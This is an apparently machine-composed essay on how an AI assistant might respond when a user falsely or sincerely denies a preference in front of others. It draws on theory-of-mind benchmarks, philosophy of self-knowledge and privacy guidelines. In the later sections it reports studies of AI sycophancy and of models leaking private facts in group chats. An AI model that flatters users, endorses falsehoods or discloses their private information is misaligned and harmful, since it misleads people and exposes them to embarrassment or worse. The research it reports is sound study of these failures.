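TactfulToM also doesn't measure how often a model would wrongly suspect an honest speaker of lying, because every conversation in it contains a white lie. That is the error that matters to someone in Dana's position whose mother really did read the books.

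A face-saving denial also differs in motive because it protects the speaker, whereas white lies protect the listener and mock politeness attacks someone. The closest cases are TactfulToM's lies that hide a mistake or get someone out of an invitation, because these benefit both the speaker and the listener. *CogToM* (2026), a broader set of theory-of-mind tests, separates white lies from "egocentric lies", which people tell to avoid a problem or get their way. It also has a category for people who say something false without knowing it, which would fit Dana if she had lost count of last winter's reading. An assistant would need to distinguish all of these from a true statement.

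### An experiment that would settle more

Researchers could learn much more by recording what people choose in private before giving them a reason to deny it.

1. Volunteers spend a month choosing free books on their own. They keep the books and note which ones are for somebody else. The selection ranges from unremarkable genres to ones their friends make fun of.
2. An assistant tells each volunteer that they would probably enjoy a certain genre. For half of them, it names one they have often chosen for themselves, and for the other half, one they have never chosen. The wrong guesses are necessary because they produce true denials for comparison.
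3. Chance decides whether the volunteer hears this alone, in front of friends, or after learning that a friend will read the conversation later.
4. The next day, the researchers ask each volunteer privately what they think of the genre and why they answered as they did. They also offer more free books in that genre, so that the answer has a small consequence.

The record of choices would show which denials were probably false, and the private questions would help separate forgetful people from embarrassed ones. Comparing the groups would show how many denials were due to the audience. Suppose 60% of romance readers deny it in front of friends and 10% deny it alone. If everyone who denies it alone would also deny it in front of friends, then about five in six of the false denials in front of friends are due to the audience, though the comparison wouldn't identify which ones.

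The researchers could then show the conversations to language models, strangers and the volunteers' friends. Some judges would see only the words, and others would also learn who was present, what the volunteer had chosen before, or both. Each judge would estimate the probability that the denial was true and the probability that the speaker made it mainly for an audience. A single verdict of "sincere" or "for show" would lose information, because a denial can be true and still be made mainly for an audience.

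High accuracy wouldn't be enough to show that a model could tell the denials apart. In the earlier example of 1,000 users, 480 of the 676 denials made in front of friends at dinner were false, and 196 of the 276 private denials were true. A model that called every dinner denial false and every private one true would be right 71% of the time in both settings without considering anything about the individual. It would also disbelieve all 196 people at dinner who truthfully denied liking romance. A useful model would have to beat that rule, and researchers should report separately how often it disbelieved people who were telling the truth.

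No published study of language models appears to have recorded people's preferences first and then given them a social reason to misstate them. Bond and colleagues came closest, but their study used a boring task as the reason, not an audience, and all the judges were human. Braghieri's research on campus opinions did vary the audience at random, but different students gave the private and public answers, so it couldn't show which individuals had misstated their views.

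Even this experiment would assume that people like what they choose for themselves in private. People who agree to let an assistant discuss their reading in front of friends are also probably harder to embarrass than most, so the experiment would tend to underestimate how often other people make false denials.

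## Does disbelieving a denial wrong the person who makes it?

Doubting a denial doesn't in itself wrong the person who makes it. It can if the doubt comes from prejudice about a group they belong to, or if the assistant treats its guess as settling something the person should decide. After Dana's denial at dinner, the assistant can reasonably think there is a 71% chance that she likes romance novels, but this doesn't entitle it to argue with her.

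It also matters whether the assistant doubts Dana's honesty or her self-knowledge. If it thinks she is lying, the insult is more obvious, but the assistant still accepts that she knows her own taste. If it thinks she is mistaken, it claims to know her mind better than she does, which challenges her first-person authority, the special weight people give to what someone says about their own mind.

### Why people usually get the last word

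The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* lists four ways in which knowledge of one's own mind may be special. It may be unusually secure, it may come from a method nobody else can use, and people may help shape the states they know about. What they say about their minds also carries a presumption of truth. A listener has to deal with this presumption, and the other three features may explain it.

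As McGeer describes the presumption in *The Moral Development of First-Person Authority* (2007), if someone who is sane, sincere and paying attention says they long for plum pudding, others should take it as true. The speaker can still be wrong, but overruling them requires strong evidence from the rest of their behaviour and a reasonable account of how they misjudged themselves.

Dana's forty requests for romances might count as strong evidence, and the explanation might be that she has lost count of what she read last winter. But most people would explain her denial at dinner as embarrassment, which is a reason to doubt her sincerity rather than her knowledge of her own taste.

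She is also an authority only on whether she likes these books. A list of her requests may be a better guide than her memory to what she has actually read.

Philosophers explain this authority in at least three ways, which give different answers about what happens when someone disbelieves her.

| Account | What Dana's denial is | What disbelieving it means |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Testimony from the best-placed witness | Disagreeing with the witness |
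| Expression | Her dislike, put into words | Thinking that there is no dislike to express |
| Commitment | A decision about what she will stand by | Refusing to let her decide |

### Reports from a privileged position

The report account holds that people can detect their own mental states in a way nobody else can. Older versions compared this to looking inward. Many modern versions propose a mechanism that reliably tracks a person's states without their noticing. On both versions, others should defer to Dana about her own mental states because she is usually right about them.

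This account fits well with the assistant's use of Bayes' rule, but it also implies that if an assistant came to judge her tastes better than she does, its judgment should override hers.

McGeer argues that accuracy can't be the whole explanation, and borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Richard Moran about a woman who perceives everything in her own mind without error but can't influence any of it. She knows what she wants only as a mind reader would. Her reports are perfectly reliable, yet something is badly wrong with her, because her wants come and go regardless of what she thinks of them.

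Gertler (2018), in *Self-Knowledge and Rational Agency*, defends the view that self-knowledge rests on evidence and answers the objection that this view turns people into spectators of their own minds. Being a spectator isn't so strange when it comes to tastes, since most people find out whether they like olives by eating one.

### Expressions of the state itself

In *Expression and Meaning*, Bar-On starts from behaviour such as hugs and groans. Someone who is delighted to see a friend may hug her or say "I'm so glad to see you". Both express the joy itself, whereas a report would express only a belief about it. Asking the speaker for evidence would be as odd as asking a person who groans how they know they are in pain.

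Earlier philosophers who held this view concluded that avowals, like groans, can't be true or false. Bar-On avoids this conclusion by separating the act of avowing from the sentence it produces. The act vents a feeling, but the sentence still makes a claim, which is false if the speaker isn't glad. *Speaking My Mind*, Owens's (2007) review of Bar-On's book of the same name, explains that listeners presume a sincere avowal is true because the act lets them perceive the state that the sentence describes.

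Suppose Dana grimaces and says, "Ugh, I can't stand those." If she feels distaste, her words and grimace both express it. But a devoted romance reader could say the same words with the same grimace. In a 2015 paper, Bar-On allows for such cases by distinguishing expressing pain from expressing one's own pain, which requires being in pain. So if Dana is expressing her own dislike, the dislike is real, but the assistant still has to work out whether she is.

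A related problem, according to Owens, is that a listener must first interpret the sounds as a meaningful act before perceiving a thought in them, and that takes some knowledge of the speaker's mind. An assistant working from a transcript has even less evidence of the speaker's mind than a listener does.

The account also suits denials that convey dislike better than those that convey indifference, which isn't a feeling anyone needs to vent. If Dana simply doesn't care about romance, her sentence is closer to a report than an expression of feeling.

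This debate continues. In *Expression and Self-Knowledge* (Bar-On and Wright, 2023), Bar-On defends the approach, while Wright criticises it and proposes a pluralist alternative. In *Expressivism, Self-Knowledge, and Describing One's Experiences*, Vaaja (2014) argues for a version that keeps some insights from its rivals, so the accounts need not exclude one another.

### Commitments the speaker has to live up to

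Moran (2004), in *Precis of Authority and Estrangement*, distinguishes between two kinds of question that people ask themselves. They answer theoretical questions, such as "What is it that I feel about him?", by discovering something already there, and deliberative questions, such as "What am I going to do now?", by deciding. Questions about one's own beliefs are often deliberative. Someone who wonders whether she believes it will rain normally thinks about the weather, not about herself, and makes up her mind in answering.

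On this view, people have authority over their attitudes because they decide what those attitudes are. *Expressing First-Person Authority* argues that listeners should therefore defer to a speaker describing her own attitude, since only she has the authority to determine it.

McGeer agrees that authority comes from agency, but thinks a decision is often only the start. Believing or wanting something involves many habits of thought and action, so the speaker has to bring her conduct into line with her words, sometimes with help. McGeer's example is Farebrother, a clergyman in George Eliot's *Middlemarch*, who is helping young Fred Vincy win the woman Farebrother himself loves. When Fred starts gambling, Farebrother is tempted to let him ruin his chances. He tells Fred so, partly to hold himself to his original resolve. Moran regards such techniques as a way of managing oneself from outside,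 while McGeer counts them as a normal part of being in charge of one's own mind.

Dana's denial could work similarly. If she wants to stop reading romances, saying so to friends who would tease her for going back makes it easier. Her sentence would then misdescribe last winter but correctly state what she now means to do. McGeer (2015), in *Mind-Making Practices*, argues that people don't lose their first-person authority just because their words and deeds conflict. Keeping it depends on whether they respond to the conflict, for example by changing their behaviour, explaining it, or taking back what they said.

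McGeer also observes that when people say something puzzling, others usually ask for an explanation or expect them to act consistently in future, rather than just revising their predictions as a scientist might. An assistant that quietly lowers its estimate from 0.80 to 0.71 and keeps recommending romances treats Dana only as something to predict.

So on the commitment account, the denial binds the assistant even if it is false about the past. The assistant can still think she probably enjoyed those books, because a decision tonight doesn't change what she enjoyed last week. But what she tries to read and like from now on is up to her. If she asks for a new romance when she is alone next week, she has changed her mind or withdrawn the denial, and the assistant shouldn't hold her to what she said at dinner.

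The account works less well for tastes than for beliefs. Bar-On points out that someone can judge that a bulldog isn't dangerous and still be frightened of it. Dana can likewise decide that romances aren't worth her time and still enjoy them. And if she denied liking them only to get through dinner, she hasn't decided anything. The assistant may not know whether she was fibbing or had made a decision, but it's worse to mistake a decision for a fib, because the assistant would then keep tempting her with something she is trying to give up. If it makes the opposite mistake, she only misses a few suggestions until she asks for more.

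McGeer adds that people owe each other this deference insofar as they treat each other as responsible agents. If that is right, an assistant could wrong Dana by insisting on its own interpretation, even about something as minor as a paperback, and even if nobody is prejudiced against romance readers.

### How people react when an AI speaks for them

Some evidence comes from *Rewriting the Self* (Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues, October 2026), a paper on cognitive reframing. This therapy technique replaces harsh thoughts about oneself with more constructive ones. In the study, 28 people wrote about a recent stressful experience, and GPT-4o rewrote each account more constructively. It kept the first person, so participants read sentences beginning with "I" that they hadn't written.

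| Measure | Scale | Average change | Participants who moved in that direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity of emotion | 1–10 | −1.39 | 21 of 28 |
| Feeling that the text was their own | 1–5 | −1.93 | 22 of 28 |
| Match with their current self | 1–5 | −1.29 | 19 of 28 |
| Match with the self they aspired to be | 1–5 | +0.61 | 15 of 28 |

The participants' comments are more informative than the drop in ownership, which isn't surprising, since a machine had written the text. One asked, "Why are you trying to be me?" Another objected to a sentence that had them commit to embracing their identity, because they didn't feel confident enough to say it out loud. Yang and colleagues describe this as committing users in advance to a future self they hadn't agreed to. The commitment account would predict such a complaint, because people have to make up their own minds.

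Other reactions were positive. The participant who asked why the AI was trying to be her also said that its use of the word "beneficial" had given her a new way to think about a past relationship. Another felt less judged by first-person text than by mental health professionals he had dealt with.

Several participants said they would accept a new perspective more easily from a voice that addressed them as "you". Dana's assistant speaks to her as a separate voice, so its guess might bother her less. But it also announces the guess to her friends, and nobody in the study had an audience.

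The sample was small and narrow. All but one of the participants were graduate students, all came from universities in the northeastern United States, and none reported a current mental health diagnosis. Each took part in a single session in the summer of 2024, with a model that is now old. No participant read a version rewritten by a person, so the study can't show whether people object to an AI speaking for them or to anyone doing so. The study also didn't involve denials of preferences, since the AI softened what people had told it rather than inferring something they hadn't.

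### When the preference carries a stigma

In *Stigma* (1963), Goffman distinguishes discredited people from discreditable ones. Others already know about a discredited person's stigmatised trait, or can see it, so the person's main task is to handle the awkwardness. A discreditable person's trait is still hidden, so the task is to control who finds out. An assistant that states an inference can turn a discreditable person into a discredited one, and is more likely to do so if the inference is correct.

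Romance novels carry only a mild stigma. For a more serious case, suppose that Paul, a primary school teacher, has asked an assistant for hangover remedies on eight weekday mornings, and once asked how long wine stays on the breath. The assistant suggests a support service for people with drinking problems. Paul replies, "I don't have a drinking problem." He may simply be right, perhaps because he was asking for his brother. Otherwise, the denial could be doing any of these things:

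- Hiding the preference. Paul knows that he drinks too much and doesn't want anyone else to know.
- Refusing the label. He would admit that he drinks more than he wants to, but "drinking problem" makes him think of people who have lost their jobs and families, and he won't count himself among them.
- Rejecting the shame. He likes wine, sometimes has too much of it, and doesn't accept that this is anything to be ashamed of.

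Paul is trying to mislead the assistant about how much he drinks only when he is hiding something. When he refuses the label, he is disputing how to classify his drinking, and when he rejects the shame, he is disputing a value judgement, which more evidence about his drinking wouldn't settle. If Paul's friends all know how much he drinks, he is already discredited and has little left to hide, so his denial in front of them is more likely to concern the label or the shame.

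### What each mistake would cost Paul

Imagine 1,000 users who have asked the same questions as Paul, of whom 300 have a drinking problem. Suppose 80% of those 300 deny it when the assistant brings it up, and so do 98% of the other 700. That makes 240 false denials and 686 true ones, so about 26% of the people who deny it have a problem.

Like Dana's denial, denying a drinking problem wouldn't be evidence of having one, even if denial is a symptom, as people often say. If all 300 people with a drinking problem denied it, they would still be only about 30% of the people who deny having one.

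The assistant can drop the subject or raise it again. The table gives invented scores for the harm each choice would do.

| | Paul has a problem | Paul has no problem |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the subject | 4 | 0 |
| Raise it again in private | 2 | 6 |
| Raise it again where others can see | 30 | 30 |

The 4 is a tenth of 40, assuming that going without help would be a harm of 40 to Paul and that asking again would lead him to get help only one time in ten. The 2 is for annoying him and perhaps making him less open. The 6 is higher because an innocent person has no good way to clear his name if the assistant keeps discounting what he says. The 30 is the same in both columns because a rumour about a teacher's drinking can end a career whether or not it is true.

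If p is the chance that Paul has a problem, the expected harm is 4p from dropping the subject and 6 − 4p from raising it again in private. Raising it again is better only if p is above 0.75. If p is 26%, raising it again would do almost five times as much expected harm as dropping it. Dropping the subject is always better where others can see. These results depend on the scores, and a more effective kind of help would lower the threshold. An immediate danger would also change the calculation. If Paul says that he has just finished a bottle of wine and is about to drive, the assistant can respond to that without deciding whether he has a drinking problem.

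The stakes are more lopsided for sexual orientation. If the assistant wrongly believes a man who says he isn't gay, he loses very little, perhaps a few useful recommendations. If it disbelieves him where others can see, he could lose his family or job and, in some countries, his freedom. So the assistant wouldn't be justified in pressing him even if it were very confident that he was gay. He also has more say over the label than Paul does. Whether Paul has a drinking problem depends partly on his health, but a man who has had relationships with men and says "I'm not gay" may be accurately describing how he identifies.

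### Disbelief as testimonial injustice

Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, describes the wrong a speaker suffers when a listener, out of prejudice, gives them less credibility than they deserve. Her central example is Tom Robinson, the Black man on trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, whose truthful testimony the white jurors reject. They wrong him both by convicting him and by treating him as someone who can't be a source of knowledge. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice*, such prejudice works through stereotypes that distort how credible a person seems.

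Some philosophers object that a speaker keeps her knowledge even if nobody believes her. That is less reassuring when the knowledge is about herself, because someone who trusts the assistant more than her own memory may start to doubt her own taste and so lose some of the knowledge she was trying to share.

An assistant doesn't fit Fricker's definition neatly. McWilliams explains in *Testimonial Injustice and the Nature of Epistemic Injustice* that Fricker holds the listener morally at fault as well as mistaken. It is doubtful that an assistant can be at fault. But people choose how the assistant weighs denials and what data it learns from, and they can be at fault if those choices build in a stereotype.

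The assistant's defence is that it doubts Dana because of the situation. Her friends have spent an hour laughing at airport fiction, and anyone at the table might be tempted to fib. Drawing on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, *Testimonial Injustice and Mutual Recognition* argues that a prejudiced listener wrongs a speaker because the disbelief relies on a principle the speaker could reasonably reject, so the listener can't justify it to them. Dana could reasonably reject the idea that women lie about what they read, but she could hardly reject the principle that people sometimes fib when their friends are teasing them, since she probably applies it to her friends.

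The defence is weaker when stigma is the reason for doubt. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 50% chance that one man likes thrillers and a 50% chance that another man is gay. Each denies it in front of relatives who are hostile to gay people but have nothing against thrillers. Suppose also that 5% of thriller readers and 60% of gay men would falsely deny it in that company, and that 98% of men would deny it if the denial were true. The chance that the first man likes thrillers then falls to about 5%, while the chance that the second man is gay falls only to about 38%.

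This calculation doesn't assume that gay men are dishonest. Thriller readers would presumably lie just as often if the truth would get them disowned. But a straight man who truthfully says he isn't gay remains under much more suspicion than a man who truthfully says he doesn't read thrillers, because his relatives are hostile to gay people. The 38% may be a fair estimate, but acting on it is harder to justify to him, because he would suffer for a prejudice that he didn't create and may be trying to survive.

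These rates are also guesses, and stereotypes can easily influence them. Suppose Amira tells her parents at dinner that she doesn't drink. The assistant might doubt her because it knows from earlier conversations that they would throw her out for drinking, or because it assumes they would from her Muslim-sounding name. It would give the same explanation either way, but in the second case it is judging her by her group rather than her situation. One way to check for this is to change only the name and see whether the estimate changes.

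Even an estimate that seems right may fail this check. The philosopher Luzzi argues that prejudices can combine so that a speaker gets exactly the credibility she deserves and still suffers an injustice. For example, the assistant might trust Amira less because it assumes her family is strict, and more because it assumes Muslim women don't drink. If the two errors cancelled out, the estimate would be correct, but the assistant would have reached it without taking Amira's word or circumstances seriously.

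## What should the assistant say when the denial is made?

When Dana denies liking romance in front of her friends, the assistant should usually drop the subject and offer something else, whether or not it believes her. It can honestly say "Sure, what would you like instead?" because that makes no claim about what she reads, and her friends learn nothing new from it. The same reply is less suitable when nobody else is listening, and it can be dangerous when someone denies something like an allergy.

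### Five possible replies

| Reply | Is it honest? | How embarrassing is it for Dana? | What do her friends learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting her: "I think you do, actually." | Yes, as an opinion | Very | The assistant doubts her |
| Citing the evidence: "You've asked me for forty romances." | Yes, though it may mislead | Extremely | What she asks for in private |
| Agreeing: "That's right, you never read romance." | No | Not at all, unless the truth comes out | Something that may be false |
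| Complying: "Sure, what would you like instead?" | Yes | Slightly | Nothing |
| Asking the next day: "Should I leave your books out of it when you have company?" | Yes | Slightly | Nothing, unless they see the message |

The assistant can honestly contradict Dana only if it presents its view as an opinion. After her denial, it estimates a 71% chance that she likes romance, so a flat "Yes, you do" would overstate its confidence. Even disagreeing as a matter of opinion starts an argument about her own taste, and people normally defer to the speaker on that.

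The assistant does the most damage if it cites her requests, even if it does so accurately. If it only contradicts her, she can still say it is wrong about her. Once her friends know she made forty requests, she has to explain them. She may have a good explanation, such as that they were for her mother, who reads three romances a week, but it will sound like an excuse.

Agreeing with Dana is the kindest reply that evening, but the assistant would be asserting something it has good reason to doubt, which is dishonest even if her denial turns out to be true. Her friends know it keeps records and would probably take its answer as a summary of them. If a friend then notices the paperbacks on the stairs, Dana will look as though she got a machine to back up her story.

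"Sorry, my mistake" is a harder case. It is true, because announcing her taste to her friends was a mistake. But they will take it to mean that the assistant was wrong about what she likes, and if the assistant chooses those words to make them think that, it is deceiving them.

By replying "Sure, what would you like instead?", the assistant agrees to stop suggesting such books, as Dana's denial requests, without saying whether the claim is true. A friend might still hear "sure" as agreement with the claim, and probably no reply can rule that out. But the assistant won't have to take the reply back, whatever Dana turns out to read.

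Asking her the next day can only supplement one of the other four replies, since the assistant still has to say something at the table. It works best as a follow-up to complying.

### Why the reply shouldn't depend on what the assistant believes

If an assistant's reply to a denial varies with its private estimate of whether the denial is true, the reply gives that estimate away. In the same way, a librarian who says "I can't discuss what people borrow" only about embarrassing loans reveals that a loan is embarrassing.

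Suppose 100 diners are in Dana's position, and 50 of them read romance. Their friends have heard the suggestion and the denial, and correctly think each diner is as likely to read romance as not. The assistant says "Sure, what would you like instead?" when it believes the diner and "Are you sure?" when it doesn't. Suppose also that it doubts 35 of the romance readers and 5 of the others.

| What the friends hear | Readers | Non-readers | Chance that the diner reads romance |
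|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 35 | 5 | 88% |
| "Sure, what would you like instead?" | 15 | 45 | 25% |
| The same reply to everyone | 50 | 50 | 50% |

The friends don't need to know how the assistant works, because after a few dinners they would notice when it asks. The five non-readers are the worst off. They told the truth, but the assistant's doubt makes their friends nearly certain they lied.

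A uniform reply is worse for the other 45 non-readers, because "Sure" under the varying policy would lower their friends' suspicion from 50% to 25%. But the assistant can't vouch for them without exposing the people it doesn't vouch for. Which matters more depends on the subject, and for anything that carries a stigma, exposure is likely to do much more harm than a little extra credibility would do good.

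More than the wording has to stay the same. The assistant could reveal doubt by pausing too long before "Sure", sounding sceptical, or following up with a suggestion that is plainly another love story with a more respectable cover. If a kitchen screen shows that the assistant has changed what it remembers, that notice is part of the reply too. The policy also has to cover harmless subjects, because an assistant that teases one guest about his thrillers but goes quiet about Dana's romances shows everyone that the romances are sensitive.

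If the assistant gives the same reply to sincere and performative denials, it doesn't have to decide which kind it is facing. No test has shown that language models can reliably tell the two apart. The assistant can also respond appropriately without disclosing its estimate of 71%.

A uniform reply can't undo the original suggestion, though. Her friends have already heard that she "would probably enjoy" the book, and the reply can only avoid adding to that. The assistant would have protected her better by recommending a few good holiday books without mentioning her.

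### Can models keep private facts out of a group conversation?

Models often fail to keep private facts private, even when instructed to. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde et al., 2026), a benchmark published in June, tested models on 562 synthetic group chats among coworkers. The model speaks for one employee in a team of 20 and has notes on that person, which mix useful information with private facts. The notes might mention a chronic illness and a wish to avoid extra work. Each chat ends with an ordinary work question, perhaps about scheduling. A good answer takes account of the wish without revealing the illness. Another model judges whether the answer states or strongly implies the private fact.

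The researchers used the same material to compare group and one-to-one conversations. They told each model either that the whole group would see its answer or that only the last person to write would. In both versions, they included a note on who shouldn't learn the private information. Six of the seven models leaked more of it in the group version. In a separate test of the group chats, the models had no such note.

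| Share of answers that leaked a private fact | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, with a note | 14% | 10% |
| Group, with a note | 27% | 23% |
| Group, without a note | 49% | 39% |
| Group, without a note but with strict privacy instructions | 9% | 9% |

Dana's assistant has no note about what her friends may know, so the rates measured without such a note are closer to her situation. Those rates may overstate the harm, because the researchers counted any disclosure as a leak, including facts that some employees wouldn't have minded sharing.

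Strict instructions worked, but they made the answers less useful. The share of GPT-5.5's answers that drew on something helpful in the notes fell from 82% to 66%, and Gemini's fell from 75% to 66%. This trade-off is probably much milder for a reply to a denial, because the assistant can ask "What would you like instead?" without knowing anything about Dana, whereas it needs to know something about the employee to answer a scheduling question.

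The benchmark also gives a reason to prefer a fixed reply to case-by-case judgement. With five friends at the table and ten private facts in memory, the assistant has 50 combinations of person and fact to consider, and a single misjudgement is a leak. To find out where the models went wrong, Ruzzetti and colleagues asked them simpler questions, such as who was in the conversation and who already knew the secret. In most leaks by GPT-5.5 and Gemini, either the model misjudged what suited the whole group or these questions detected no failure. When they detected none, the model had apparently understood the situation and leaked anyway.

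The chats were synthetic and set in workplaces, where the rules about who may know what are clearer than among friends. Both GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have successors, which may be more discreet. Nobody has tested the uniform reply in this way.

### Is going along with a denial flattery?

An assistant that never challenges Dana's account of herself might seem to be flattering her. Researchers call the general problem social sycophancy, which Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) define in *Social Sycophancy* as excessively preserving a user's face. They include both of Brown and Levinson's kinds of face, so a model can be sycophantic by praising someone or by failing to correct them.

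Their benchmark, ELEPHANT, looks for five behaviours:

- reassuring the user without any criticism
- telling users they were right when other people judged them to be wrong
- hedging when the user needs direct advice
- suggesting ways of coping when the user needs to change the situation
- accepting a questionable assumption in what the user asks

The researchers gave 3,027 personal questions to eight models, all now old, and compared their answers with answers written by people. The models reassured the user in 76% of answers, compared with 22% for people, and accepted the user's framing in 90%, compared with 60% for people. *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a paper on relationship advice, describes a later version of ELEPHANT that measures validation, indirectness, framing and moral judgement.

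The definition covers only *excessive* protection of face, where the user needs guidance or a challenge and doesn't get it. "Sure, what would you like instead?" doesn't meet that definition, because nobody at dinner needs to settle what Dana reads in order to choose a book for the beach. Mechanical scoring might well count the reply as accepting Dana's framing anyway.

The harm that researchers have measured comes from endorsement. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. It also reported three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model were about 25% more convinced that they had been in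 the right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

Another experiment varied the style of the reply separately from its content. How right people felt and how willing they were to make amends depended on whether the AI took their side, while a warm or neutral tone made no significant difference. This supports separating tact from sycophancy, though none of the experiments involved a model that declined to pursue a subject.

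One way to tell whether a reply drops the subject or endorses a falsehood is to imagine that the truth comes out the next day. The assistant could still stand by "Sure, what would you like instead?" but not by "That's right, you never read romance." It also shouldn't say "Of course not, you have far better taste than that," because praising Dana for the denial is flattery even if she really does dislike romance.

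Going along with her denial can turn into sycophancy later. Suppose she makes fun of a friend at dinner for reading romances, and the next morning, alone, she asks the assistant whether that was unfair. If the assistant replied, "You were only being honest about your taste," it would be using a doubtful denial to excuse her behaviour. Her own requests are relevant to the judgement she is asking for. The assistant should say that the joke may have hurt her friend, and that she seems to have enjoyed similar books herself.

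Developers have an incentive to build assistants that go along with the denial. Participants in the 2026 experiments trusted the sycophantic models more and were more inclined to use them again. They also rated the two kinds of model as equally objective, according to HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026). If a company trains its assistant on users' ratings, Dana's thumbs-up for "That's right, you never read romance" would teach it to say such things more often.

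### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced a revision on 29 October 2026, organises the spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes honesty as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. An assistant that follows this value cannot tell Dana's friends that she never reads romance.

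The revision also has a new section on memories and past conversations. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article for IT professionals, describes several of its rules. Models shouldn't mention something merely because they know it. They should distinguish what a user said from what the model inferred, and an inferred preference should never override the user's explicit instructions. They should also respect contextual integrity, the view that information should flow according to the norms of the setting where someone shared it. The suggestion at dinner broke at least the first and last of these rules.

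OpenAI's examples show how it expects models to be discreet without lying. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who has told ChatGPT she is pregnant and wants to email her colleagues about changing restaurants. The email should mention only dietary restrictions. Another user is planning a birthday for a friend who has recently stopped drinking. The model writes an invitation to ramen and mini-golf and doesn't mention his sobriety. In both cases the model withholds a private fact by talking about something else, much as an assistant does when it asks "What would you like instead?"

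OpenAI warns models against both following instructions too literally and privately deciding what someone "really" wants. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that allows a model to help a user reflect, but not to treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made. An assistant that thinks "she'll want the romance once they've gone home" may be right, but it should wait for her to ask.

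If Dana turns to the speaker and asks, "Why on earth would you say that?", two of OpenAI's rules conflict. KIberblick reports that models should give full and accurate answers about how they used context, but a full answer would list her requests in front of her friends. "I can go through that with you later" is honest and keeps the list private. The assistant should give that answer about anyone's history, however dull, or people will infer from the postponement that there is something to hide.

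The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models prohibits even white lies, such as claiming to love a disappointing present. It also prohibits creating a false impression with technically true statements, which would rule out "Sorry, my mistake" if the aim was to mislead. But Claude may keep its opinions to itself. It should also interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives.

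Thezvi contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. For Dana's dinner, the two approaches appear to lead to the same result, since both allow silence but not a false assurance. However, OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect the updated Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

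### Asking Dana when nobody else is there

If Dana makes the same denial while alone, the main reason for a uniform reply no longer applies, because no friend is present to interpret the reply. The assistant can then explain its suggestion: "OK. I suggested it because you've asked for a lot of romances. Were they for someone else?" OpenAI encourages this sort of openness. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example in which a model comparing job offers may use a priority the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it states the assumption and lets the user correct it. On a shared account, the assistant should leave out the reference to past requests, since someone else may read the exchange later.

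A study of online meetings suggests that people want an assistant to ask them things even when it doesn't need to. In *Observe, Ask, Intervene*, Houtti, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built a "virtual co-host" that measured how long each person spoke. It sent private questions to those who had said little, such as whether they had felt able to express themselves. Depending on the answers, it could privately advise the host or the person who was talking most. Sixty-eight people took part in 12 groups, seven of which had the co-host, and the researchers interviewed 18 people who had interacted with it.

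Almost all the interviewees preferred a co-host that asked before it intervened. Many worried that it might misread them, so the researchers told them to assume that it could assess their internal states perfectly, but they still wanted it to ask. One said they liked "retaining agency", and another didn't want it to contact the host without checking first.

This matters for Dana because it gives a reason for asking beyond accuracy. If accuracy were the only reason, a good enough model of her taste would make the question unnecessary. These participants thought the decision to act on their feelings was theirs, however well the machine understood those feelings. The evidence is thin, however, because it comes from a handful of interviews, mainly with students, about an imaginary ability that the simple prototype didn't have.

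The study also offers some guidance on how to ask:

- Ask privately. Participants expected that a public display of who had talked too much or too little would embarrass people. Even those who had been talked over didn't want to see others called out.
- Ask once, and make it a yes-or-no question. Of the 17 people who received three questions, 14 answered at least one, 11 answered the first two, and seven answered all three.
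- Don't expect the message to change anyone's mind. One host did 68.7% of the talking and ignored the co-host's advice, reasoning that anyone with something to say would have said it.

The co-host was asking quiet participants who hadn't yet said how they felt, but Dana has already said that she doesn't read romance. Asking her "Do you really dislike it?" would show that the assistant doubts her. The question in the table is about the assistant's behaviour, and whether it should avoid mentioning her books when she has company. She can say yes whether she was lying, was telling the truth, or has just decided to give up romances, and she doesn't have to explain which. The assistant should ask this question after every such denial she makes in company, because if it asks only when it disbelieves her, she will be able to tell from the question that it doubts her.

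### When a friend asks outright

After Dana's denial, one of her friends might ask the assistant, "Well, does she read romance or not?" The assistant can't just move on then, because the friend has asked it directly.

"You'd have to ask Dana" is the best answer, provided the assistant would say the same about Proust. If it confirms that she reads Proust but tells people to ask her about romance, it has effectively confirmed that she reads romance too. The friend may be suspicious anyway, since the assistant was discussing her taste a minute earlier. A consistent policy of not reporting on one person's reading to another would have prevented both problems.

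A plain "no" would protect Dana better for the evening, but it would be a lie to a third person. In an OpenAI example about such lies, recounted by Clubic, a user tells ChatGPT to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means, and the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. ChatGPT may not invent a death in the family. It has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. By the same reasoning, if Dana says "Tell them I don't read romance", the assistant shouldn't confirm it. It can say "I'll leave that one to you", which is mildly awkward for her but much less so than the list of requests would be.

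### When a false denial could hurt someone

Dropping the subject does little harm when the worst result is a dull book. It is riskier when someone denies having an allergy or taking a medicine, because the assistant may then help them do something dangerous.

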